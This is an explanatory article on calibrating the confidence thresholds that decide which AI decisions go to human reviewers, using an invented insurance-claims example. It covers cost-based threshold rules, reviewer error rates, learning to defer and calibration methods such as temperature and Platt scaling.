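# Calibrating confidence thresholds for human review against reviewers' override rates

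## How confidence routing and human review work

Confidence routing divides decisions between an AI system and human reviewers. The system answers every case and estimates how likely each answer is to be right. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the answer takes effect at once. Otherwise, a person reviews the case and either keeps or replaces the answer. The method suits work where there are too many cases for people to review them all but a wrong answer does real damage, such as fraud detection, medical triage, content moderation and insurance claims. Organisations often adjust the threshold based on how often reviewers change the AI's answers.

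The insurer Allianz runs a system of this kind for pet insurance. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, customers upload an invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and compare them with the policy. Uncertain cases go to human experts. In Germany, 49.7% of pet claims went through fully automatically in 2025. That figure measures how much the insurer has automated, not how many of the automatic decisions were right, which is harder to measure.

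### One claim from upload to log

A hypothetical insurer handles 100,000 claims a month. A policyholder uploads an invoice for a cracked windscreen. The AI reads it, checks the policy and answers that the insurer should pay €420, with a confidence score of 0.85. A confidence score is the number an AI system attaches to an answer to show how likely it is to be right, so 0.85 should mean a 15% chance that €420 is wrong.

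Whether it means that depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated system gives answers 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. The windscreen answer is either right or wrong, so nobody can check its confidence score from that answer alone. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes perfect calibration in its mathematical treatment of routing, but an insurer has to test for it.

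Next the software compares the score with the threshold, the confidence below which a case goes to a human reviewer. The insurer has set the threshold at 0.90, so the windscreen claim becomes a routed case. With a score of 0.95, it would have been an auto-accepted case, and the insurer would have paid the €420 without any employee looking at the invoice. The routing rate is the share of all cases that the software routes.

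Somebody has to build this comparison into the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists common but flawed assumptions about oversight, including that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people. A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to stop.

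Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a review service that selects cases either by a confidence threshold or by drawing a set percentage at random. Muric and Minton use two thresholds because their score is the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes, such as valid insurance claims. Scores near 0 and near 1 both indicate high confidence, and the doubtful cases lie in between. With cut-offs at 0.10 and 0.90, their rule is equivalent to a single threshold of 0.90 on confidence in the answer. The two rules differ if an insurer considers wrong payments worse than wrong refusals, or the reverse, and so requires more confidence for one decision than for the other.

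The windscreen claim now reaches a reviewer, who has the invoice, the policy and the AI's figure of €420 on her screen. She notices that the policy carries a €40 excess and changes the amount to €380, which is an override. The EU's AI Act provides for a human overseer of a high-risk system who can "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that passage into questions for developers. For insurance systems outside the high-risk category, the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, lists human oversight and record keeping among the areas that an insurer's risk management should consider.

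The last step is to log the case. AWS's review service records why a case went to a person as a list of conditions, each marked "true" or "false". *Amazon A2I 输出数据*, the Chinese edition of AWS's documentation, also describes fields for the AI's original response and the human's answer. For the windscreen claim, a usable entry would hold the €420, the score of 0.85, that day's threshold and the reviewer's €380.

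Reviewers don't answer auto-accepted claims, so the log can contain overrides only for routed cases. A log entry also doesn't establish whether the AI or the reviewer was right. If the insurer had waived the excess for windscreens, €420 was correct and the reviewer introduced the error. Determining who was right requires adjudication, a further and more careful judgment of the case.

### The running example

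The figures below for the insurer's month are all invented. Real scores would spread over the whole range instead of falling on four values.

| Confidence score | Claims a month | Error rate | Wrong answers | With the threshold at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | Auto-accepted |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | Auto-accepted |
| 0.85 | 12,000 | 15% | 1,800 | Routed |
| 0.65 | 8,000 | 35% | 2,800 | Routed |
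| All | 100,000 | 6.2% | 6,200 | 80,000 auto-accepted, 20,000 routed |

The scores here are perfectly calibrated, and the routing rate is 20%. The 20,000 routed claims include 4,600 wrong answers (23%), while the 80,000 auto-accepted claims include 1,600 (2%). The threshold therefore routes a fifth of the claims to reviewers, and that fifth contains about three quarters of the errors.

The marginal band, the cases just on either side of the threshold, is relevant to any decision to move it, because a small move changes only whether these cases are reviewed. In the example, these are the groups at 0.85 and 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would release 12,000 claims without review, including 1,800 with wrong answers. Raising it to 0.97 would send reviewers another 20,000 claims, including 1,000 with wrong answers. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the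 cost of an error.

A model that sends more cases to human review is not necessarily less accurate. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searches a patient's record, answers a question (for example, whether kidney injury followed a CT scan) and states its confidence. A rule then accepts the answer or passes it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

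Four rates describe the routing and the review together:

| Symbol | Name | Definition | Needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Override rate | Share of routed cases in which the reviewer changes or rejects the AI's answer | The log |
| e | Error rate | Share of the AI's answers that are wrong, in whatever group of cases is named | The right answers for that group |
| s | Catch rate | Share of the AI's wrong answers that a reviewer overrides | Cases with known AI errors |
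| f | False override rate | Share of the AI's right answers that a reviewer overrides | Cases with AI answers known to be right |

The insurer can read only O directly from the log. Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer, for whom s is 100% and f is 0%, and under that assumption O equals the error rate of the routed claims, 23%. With real reviewers, O and the error rate can differ. To measure s, the insurer can add seeded cases, which contain a known AI error, to the review queue. Security staff who screen luggage by X-ray already work under a similar scheme, Threat Image Projection, which EDPS describes. It inserts fictional threat items at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners which ones they found and which they missed. To check for errors that no reviewer sees, the insurer can use a random audit, which reviews a sample of auto-accepted cases drawn by chance with known probabilities.

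### Three review arrangements

The windscreen reviewer saw the AI's answer before she made up her mind. In this answer-first arrangement, changing or rejecting the answer is an override in the strict sense, because the reviewer knows what the AI said. Her acceptances are harder to interpret. She may have checked the claim and agreed, or she may have taken the answer on trust, a tendency researchers call automation bias. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That percentage alone doesn't show how often the officers weighed the case for themselves.

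In blind review, the reviewer answers without seeing the AI's answer, and software then compares the two. If the reviewer writes €380 and the AI's answer is €420, that is a disagreement but not an override, and the insurer still needs a rule for which amount to pay. The benefit is that the AI's answer cannot influence the reviewer's judgment.

In some designs, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer and can then revise it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of generative models to build and test software, treats this recorded first judgment as a condition of effective human review. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched from their first estimate to the AI's. The AI was right in 29 of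 these. In the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, the experts had been right and the advice misled them. A log from a design that shows the AI's answer first would have recorded these 67 cases only as acceptances. A reviewer who keeps her own answer after seeing that the AI's differs has overridden the AI in the strict sense.

In action approval, a person approves or refuses an action proposed by an AI agent before it happens. AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an Australian claim for AUD 250 of food that spoiled in a power cut. Separate agents verify the cover, confirm the storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. Another agent writes a summary, and a human makes the payment decision. Every claim reaches a person, so no confidence threshold selects among them.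 Refusing a payout still counts as an override in the strict sense, because the payout is the AI's answer to the claim. Refusing a step in a longer task doesn't count, because it blocks one action without correcting any answer, and the agent may try another way.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on what people are approving. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an individual action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Approval logs also miss some interventions, because a user can correct the agent by stopping it halfway, without refusing a prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions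 of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%.

### How organisations read the override rate

People usually take a low override rate, O, in the review log to mean that the system sends reviewers too many cases, and conclude that the threshold can be lowered to reduce their work. They take a high rate to mean that the model is poor.

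Software vendors give similar advice, which shows that the practice exists but doesn't show that it works. Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, a guide for users of a classification service, recommends a lower threshold for automatic acceptance when too many correct predictions land in review. But customers will often know that a prediction was correct only because a reviewer accepted it. LoopDesk's *Tuning thresholds* is more careful. It sorts cases into bins by confidence, plots the override rate in each bin, and has the user move the threshold until the next bin's override rate exceeds the error the user will tolerate. It also warns against moving the threshold merely because the queue is long. But it presents the chart as a calibration plot, even though the chart's only measure of accuracy is the reviewers' own decisions.

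Both readings can fail, because O depends on the reviewers and the selection of cases as well as on the model. If the insurer's reviewers accept everything, O is 0%, which looks like a reason to route fewer claims, even though 4,600 wrong answers a month pass through review uncorrected. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing at all. Real reviewers can come close to that. In a study for Anthropic, 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused the one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, though Anthropic published the result in support of replacing such prompts with an automatic check. Managers can also hold O down. EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's public employment service discouraged or prohibited overrides. A high O can be just as misleading. The threshold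 selects doubtful claims, so perfect reviewers would override 23% of them even though the model is wrong on only 6.2% of all claims. Reviewers who missed every error and overturned 4,600 correct answers would produce the same 23%. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) adds that experts may override more when they can see a low score beside an answer, and that high-stakes cases may show more overrides because experts examine them more closely. O also always excludes the 1,600 errors among the auto-accepted claims.

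## Where the threshold should sit, given the costs

The right threshold depends on what a review costs and how much loss it is likely to prevent, so the override rate alone can't determine it. Suppose the insurer spends $4 on each review and loses $100 on average whenever a wrong answer takes effect, counting wrong payments, complaints and the work of correcting mistakes. Both figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

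### A reviewer who is always right

The simplest case is a reviewer who corrects every wrong answer and leaves every right one alone. If the software accepts a claim, the expected loss is the error rate e times $100. If it routes the claim, the insurer pays $4 and loses nothing else. Routing is cheaper when

e × $100 > $4,

that is, when e is above 4%. For calibrated scores, the error rate is 1 minus the confidence score, so

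threshold = 1 − (review cost / error cost) = 1 − 4/100 = 0.96.

With perfect reviewers, the insurer's threshold of 0.90 is too low. The insurer doesn't review the 20,000 claims at 0.95, although each carries an expected loss of $5 and a review costs $4. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would add $80,000 a month in reviews and prevent 1,000 errors, worth $100,000. Claims at 0.99 carry an expected loss of only $1, so reviewing them would waste money.

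The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prices. If an error cost $20, the threshold would be 0.80, and if it cost $400, the threshold would be 0.99. An insurer that copies another company's threshold is therefore assuming the same ratio. Even within one company, a single threshold may not be enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software that reads financial documents and concludes that no one threshold is generally best for every field, because fields differ in the cost of an error, the cost of a review and the skill of the reviewers. It also calls for a documented process behind the cost figures, which seems wise for a number like the $100, since the whole calculation depends on it.

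The rule, now known as Chow's rule, dates from early work on character recognition. Chow (1957) treated machine recognition of characters as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow (1970) dealt with the trade-off between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, gave a compact version for two classes, which rejects a case if the probability of the more likely class is below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection. Their threshold is never below one half, because the more likely of two classes always has at least that probability.

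DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents in *Act or Escalate?*, where an agent makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and either acts or escalates the decision to a person. They prove that, if the estimates are perfectly calibrated, the only threshold that minimises expected cost is 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. When an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. The insurer's errors cost 25 times as much as its reviews, which gives the 96% threshold.

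The proof compares the same two costs at each probability. The threshold is unique only if the scores spread over the whole range. The running example has only four scores, so any threshold above 0.95 and up to 0.99 gives the same total cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or vary with context, and they show that a consistent bias in the confidence estimates raises the expected cost. Their model also defines the right answer as whatever the human prefers, so an escalated decision is always correct.

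### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose an insurer's reviewers override 80% of the AI's wrong answers (s = 0.80) and 3% of its right ones (f = 0.03), whatever the confidence score. Suppose also that when they override a wrong answer, they always replace it with the right one, and that overriding a right answer costs $100, the same as an error by the AI.

A review now avoids s × e × $100 of expected loss from the AI's errors. It also adds f × (1 − e) × $100, because the reviewer spoils some right answers, and it still costs $4. Routing pays when

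s × e × 100 − f × (1 − e) × 100 > 4.

Solving for e gives

e > (review cost / error cost + f) / (s + f) = (0.04 + 0.03) / (0.80 + 0.03) = 8.4%.

The threshold is therefore 0.916 instead of 0.96. With s = 1 and f = 0, the formula turns back into Chow's rule.

| Confidence score | Claims | Errors the reviewers would catch | Right answers they would spoil | Loss avoided per review | After paying $4 |
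|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 8,000 | 2,240 | 156 | $26.05 | $22.05 |
| 0.85 | 12,000 | 1,440 | 306 | $9.45 | $5.45 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 800 | 570 | $1.15 | −$2.85 |
| 0.99 | 60,000 | 480 | 1,782 | −$2.17 | −$6.17 |

The claims at 0.95 are no longer worth reviewing. Reviewers would correct 800 of them but introduce errors into 570, so the insurer would spend $80,000 to avoid 230 errors, worth $23,000. The existing threshold of 0.90 is a good one for these reviewers, although it was too low for perfect ones. At 0.99, human review would add more errors than it removed, so it would not be worthwhile even if it were free. Reviewing all 100,000 claims would cost the insurer $805,400 a month in reviews and remaining errors, compared with $620,000 for no review.

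Most of the shift comes from false overrides. If the reviewers still missed a fifth of the errors but never made a right answer wrong, the break-even error rate would be 5%, close to the 4% for perfect reviewers. Even a 3% false override rate matters because nearly all the answers in a high-confidence group are right, so reviewers have many chances to make a right answer wrong.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shortens the formula by combining both kinds of mistake into one number, the error rate that remains after review. Review then pays if confidence is below 1 − remaining error rate − review cost / error cost. This is easier to use because an insurer needs to measure only one thing about its reviewers. But the remaining error rate depends on which claims they see. In the example, it is 3.85% for claims at 0.95 confidence and 5.55% for claims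 at 0.85, where there are more errors to miss. An insurer using this formula should therefore measure the rate on claims close to the threshold.

Review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the routed cases, as Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. For one of their routing methods, reviewers had to be right on more than 93.05% of the routed cases to improve accuracy. In simulations, 92.7% of decisions were right without review, 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time.

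Adjusting the routing rule for poor reviewers helps only partly. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, a rule adjusted for this sent 36.8% of days to review instead of 44.0%, and the average daily cost, measured in units of one review, fell from 1.994 to 1.563. But only 84.2% of the final decisions were right, well below the model's accuracy on its own.

These simulated reviewers were equally reliable on easy and hard days, which is unlikely to be true of real people. The running example has the same weakness, because it uses one catch rate for every confidence score. Reliability may also depend on the threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive, so the best threshold depends on how many cases it sends to review.

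### When reviews are scarce

At these costs the insurer should review 20,000 claims a month. If its staff can review only 10,000, it should rank the claims by the loss a review would avoid and work down the list until the staff run out of time. They would review all 8,000 claims at 0.65 and 2,000 of the 12,000 at 0.85. The last of these reviews avoids $9.45 of loss.

The threshold is now a cutoff in a ranking. The $4 price no longer affects which claims people see, but the mix of incoming claims does. If the number of claims at 0.65 doubled next month and costs stayed the same, those claims would take up all 10,000 reviews, and every claim at 0.85 would go through unreviewed.

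The ranking also shows that the next review would avoid another $9.45, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that amount for it in overtime. If it could buy the missing 10,000 reviews at the normal $4, it would gain $5.45 on each, or $54,500 a month.

A limit on review capacity lowers the requirements on the confidence score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, notes that a score often only needs to rank cases accurately. If the claims at 0.85 were wrong 12% of the time instead of 15%, the insurer would still review the same 10,000 claims. It would need the true error rates only to decide whether to buy more capacity or leave some of its existing capacity unused.

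When some errors cost more than others, the insurer should rank claims by expected saving instead of by confidence. Suppose an error on a large claim costs $1,000, whether the AI or the reviewer makes it. Reviewing a large claim with a score of 0.95 then avoids an expected loss of $11.50, while reviewing an ordinary claim with a score of 0.85 avoids only $9.45. The large claim should be reviewed first, even though its confidence score is higher.

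Yu and colleagues prove that this ranking minimises cost under a review budget, provided the reviewers stop when the expected saving reaches zero. Spare capacity alone doesn't justify reviewing more claims. If the insurer had staff for 40,000 reviews and paid $4 for each one, using the second 20,000 on claims at 0.95 would lose it $57,000 a month. But if the staff are on fixed salaries and would otherwise be idle, an extra review costs nothing, and reviewing a claim at 0.95 saves $1.15. Reviewing claims at 0.99 still isn't worthwhile, because it does harm.

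Their proof also explains why extra reviews bring diminishing returns. Reviewers take the most valuable cases first, so each review saves no more than the one before. In the example, the first 8,000 reviews avoid $26.05 each, the next 12,000 avoid $9.45 each, and the 20,000 after that avoid $1.15 each. The argument assumes that reviewing one case doesn't change the value of reviewing another, which wouldn't hold if reviewers got tired.

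### Two thresholds

When a task has only two possible answers, Chow's rule gives the same kind of paired cutoffs that Muric and Minton use. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of a rejection to c, which makes the cutoffs 1 − c and c. With the insurer's prices and perfect reviewers, the cutoffs would be 0.96 and 0.04.

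Muric and Minton start from a review budget instead of a price. If a claim has probability p of being valid and the software picks the likelier answer, its chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A perfect reviewer would improve accuracy by that amount, which is greatest at p = 0.5. The insurer therefore gets the most right answers by reviewing the claims nearest 0.5 and moving the two thresholds outwards until it has used up the budget.

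Researchers simulated 900 pairs of thresholds, running each pair 100 times on 10,000 cases. Their main measure was F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the system accepts false positives or misses true ones. For each level of review, they kept the pair with the highest F1, which gives a curve of the best available results. In the simulation where the AI's scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases allowed an F1 of about 0.93, and more review raised it by diminishing amounts. The best pair for F1 need not be symmetric around 0.5, so an organisation should choose its measure before its thresholds.

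Muric and Minton also ran the procedure on their own company's record-matching system and obtained an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases under review. However, they had no true labels for those records, so they calculated F1 from the system's scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. An overconfident system could produce an equally impressive curve. The result does support the claim that the amount of review needed depends heavily on how many cases have scores in the uncertain middle range.

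They leave unequal error costs to later work, and two thresholds are most useful when those costs differ. Yu and colleagues set the cost of missing a dangerously warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at 3 times. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" is then worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "warm" if its chance is above 33.3%. These limits correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.99 and about 0.67. The insurer might decide that wrongly refusing a claim costs $400 and wrongly paying one costs $100. With perfect reviewers, it would need a confidence of 0.99 to refuse a claim automatically and 0.96 to pay one.

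When costs are this unequal, changing the automatic answer is an alternative to review. Yu and colleagues tested a policy that used no reviewers and chose the cheaper prediction given the two error costs. It cost 0.596 a day. Chow's rule with perfect reviewers cost less, at 0.416, and needed a review on 31.0% of days. But the policy built for reviewers who were right 70% of the time cost 1.563, more than twice as much as using a better cutoff and no reviewers. An insurer that mainly fears wrongful refusals should check whether paying its doubtful small claims would be cheaper than examining them. Yu and colleagues describe their cost figures as illustrative, so the comparison shows that review can cost more than changing the automatic answer, but not how often it does.

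### Predicting where the reviewer will be right

A single confidence threshold can't account for reviewers being better at some kinds of claims than others. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 98% of errors on broken glass claims and change 0.5% of right answers to wrong ones, while on storm damage they catch 40% and change 3%. Reviewing a glass claim at 0.95 confidence then avoids about $4.43 in expected losses, slightly more than the review costs. Reviewing a storm claim at 0.85 avoids $3.45, which is less than the review costs. The insurer should therefore review the glass claim and accept the AI's answer on the storm claim, even though the AI is more confident about the glass claim.

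Methods for this problem are called learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that accuracy is highest if the system passes a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. The cost of the expert's time is easy to add to this rule. The reject option is the special case in which every deferral carries the same fixed penalty, regardless of the expert's accuracy.

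The method needs examples with both the true answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag train a single model to learn the task and the expert's strengths together. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". Training always pushes the model towards the right answer, and also towards deferral on examples the expert got right.

A simpler approach, training the AI first and then comparing its accuracy with an estimate of the expert's on each kind of case, can fail. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, in which a simple model can handle the smaller group but not both at once, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably does badly on each. If training takes the expert into account, the model can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.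 An insurer that buys a finished model may not be able to retrain it, but it could still estimate catch rates for each type of claim and adjust its thresholds.

More elaborate routing doesn't always lower costs. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the river data, two versions of learning to defer that left the original model unchanged cost 1.048 and 1.310 a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. This was a limited test of learning to defer, because the simulated experts used for training were right 90% of the time, with no particular strengths for the method to discover, and only 707 training cases were available. Yu and colleagues also built a separate model to predict the AI's errors from six kinds of signal. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did but cost 0.567 a day, partly because it had to estimate risks around 1% from few examples. It cost less than Chow's rule for six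 of 13 prediction models. For an insurer whose scores are already well calibrated, a plain threshold seems the sensible place to start.

Learning to defer also takes the expert's decisions as given. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that people may decide differently once they have seen the AI's advice. In their theoretical model, a person treats the advice as independent evidence even when it rests on information she already has, so she counts that information twice. Seeing the advice can make her decisions better or worse, depending on how much her information overlaps with the AI's. Catch rates measured in blind review may therefore not apply to reviewers who see the AI's answer first.

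### An experiment with human and AI fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a confidence threshold with real people. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models and obtained careful human labels of each as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker then judged each sentence 50 times, searching the web each time. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence score was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

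The researchers also had 475 people recruited online rate the same sentences without seeing the AI's verdicts, which gave about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. Because people had rated every sentence, the researchers could calculate afterwards how well any threshold would have worked. They chose 0.62. They used the AI's rating when its confidence was above that, and the human raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

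| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI above the threshold, people below it | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence found by the AI | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the result, because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. On the 280 routed sentences, people were 71.3% accurate and the AI was 60.5% accurate, which meets the break-even condition from the river study. The overall gain was 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences. It was statistically significant, but the researchers picked the threshold from among the best performers on the same sentences, so the 89.3% figure is probably a little high. The finding doesn't depend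 on that exact choice, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

The threshold is far below the insurer's 0.916 because these raters made many more mistakes than the insurer's reviewers. The researchers maximised accuracy without counting the cost of human time. Including pay for the several people who rated each sentence would have lowered the best threshold further.

Jain and colleagues next tried nine ways of letting the AI help the human raters. Only one produced a significant improvement on the 280 difficult sentences. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's verdict, raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters saw the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or its confidence, they did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. A follow-up round collected enough evidence-assisted ratings for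 a majority vote and produced the 91.3% in the table.

Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Results from a third wave make this more plausible. Unassisted individual raters were right 82.7% of the time over the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and combining these unassisted raters with the AI at the same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy. Showing raters evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. If the insurer's reviewers improved in the same way, s would rise or f would fall, and the threshold that suited them at the start would become too low.

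## Making the confidence score match the error rate

The cost rule uses an error rate, which the software can estimate only from its confidence score. If the scores are inaccurate, the threshold will be wrong too, even if the costs were worked out carefully.

Suppose 12% of the claims with a score of 0.95 are wrong, instead of the 5% the score implies. With the insurer's imperfect reviewers, review saves money once the error rate exceeds 8.4%, so these 20,000 claims should be reviewed. Each review would cost $4 and avoid $6.96 of expected loss. But the software accepts them all because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.90, which leaves the insurer $59,200 a month worse off than if it had reviewed them.

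The simplest kind of miscalibration is a constant bias, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out its effect on routing. If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the score is p + μ, the software routes the case when

p + μ < threshold, which is the same as p < threshold − μ.

The bias therefore shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If every score is 5 points too high, a threshold of 0.90 works like a threshold of 0.85 on accurate scores. An insurer that knew this could correct for it by raising the threshold to 0.95. But the bias usually varies across scores, as in the example above, so the insurer has to check each part of the range.

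### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram shows the result of that check. The insurer draws a random sample of claims at every level of confidence, including auto-accepted ones, and has experts establish the right answers. It sorts the claims into bins by score and calculates the average score and the share of right answers in each bin. Then it plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

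Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the standard formula:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share right − average score|.

The next table applies it to two invented systems with the same scores as the running example. System A is overconfident only at 0.95, and system B only at 0.65.

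| Score | Share of claims | Right, system A | Adds to ECE | Right, system B | Adds to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 99% | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 88% | 0.014 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 12% | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 8% | 65% | 0 | 30% | 0.028 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.014 | | 0.028 |

System B has twice the average calibration error of System A but routes claims correctly, because a claim scored 0.65 goes to a reviewer whether the AI gets 65% or 30% of such claims right. System A wastes $59,200 a month. A gap between score and accuracy changes the routing decision only if it puts the true error rate on the other side of the break-even point. At 0.95, a gap of 3.4 points is enough. At 0.65, accuracy would have to be about 27 points above the score. Calibration therefore matters for routing mostly in the marginal band, and ECE gives that band no special weight.

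Wide bins can also hide the problem. Ten equal-width bins, a common default, would put the claims at 0.95 and 0.99 together. System A's scores in that combined bin average 98%, and the system is right 96.25% of the time, so a 7-point gap at 0.95 shows up as a gap of less than 2 points. Narrow bins near the threshold avoid this but need enough claims in each. If the true error rate at 0.95 is 5%, a sample of 100 claims could easily show anything from 1% to 9%, which is too wide a range to determine whether those claims are worth reviewing. A sample of 400 would usually show between 3% and 7%.

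ECE is also a poor way to choose between vendors. If two models give every answer a confidence of 1.0, the more accurate one gets the lower ECE, even though their confidence scores are equally useless. Yang and colleagues found the same effect in real models, where larger differences in accuracy tended to come with larger differences in ECE. When they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse. An insurer comparing two models would learn more from each one's error rate just above and below the intended threshold.

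### Calibration is not ranking

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which claims people should review. The insurer's AI is right on 93.8% of claims. If the software gave every claim a score of 0.938, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but any threshold would send either all 100,000 claims to review or none.

This score lacks ranking, the tendency of right answers to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The scores in the running example have an AUROC of about 0.85.

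Scores can also keep claims in the right order without matching the error rates. If a programming mistake squared every score, 0.95 would become 0.90 and 0.65 would become 0.42, but the order of the claims wouldn't change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that accuracy on the most confident part of a set stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. But an insurer applying the cost rule to the squared scores would send far too many claims to review.

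People do confuse ranking with calibration. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a scientific peer review. They call its scores well-calibrated because right predictions average 0.91 confidence and wrong ones 0.72. Those averages are evidence that the scores rank right predictions above wrong ones, but they would look much the same if predictions scored 0.90 were right only 80% of the time. The routing still works on their test data, where they measured its accuracy directly. With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier handles 79% of reviews automatically and gets 94.7% of those right. But the two averages don't justify using 0.80 as a probability in a cost formula.

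Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because it requires only a better mapping from scores to probabilities, while poor ranking requires a better score.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all adjust the scores of a trained model. Each needs a set of cases with scores and checked answers. The set should cover the whole range of scores and exclude cases the model trained on, because the model is usually more accurate on those than on new ones. Reviewers' decisions are a weak substitute for checked answers.

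Temperature scaling changes one number. The insurer

1. converts each score c into log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), which turns 0.95 into 2.94;
2. divides all the log-odds by the same number T, the temperature;
3. converts the results back into probabilities;
4. picks the T that gives the checked outcomes the highest probability overall.

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. The original method divides the model's raw scores for every possible answer by T, which requires access to the model's internals. The version above needs only the confidence score. A few hundred checked claims are often enough, since T is the only number to estimate.

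Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, then converts the result back to a probability. The insurer fits both numbers in one logistic regression on the right and wrong outcomes. The added constant lets the method raise or lower all the scores, which temperature scaling can't do, and it needs only slightly more data.

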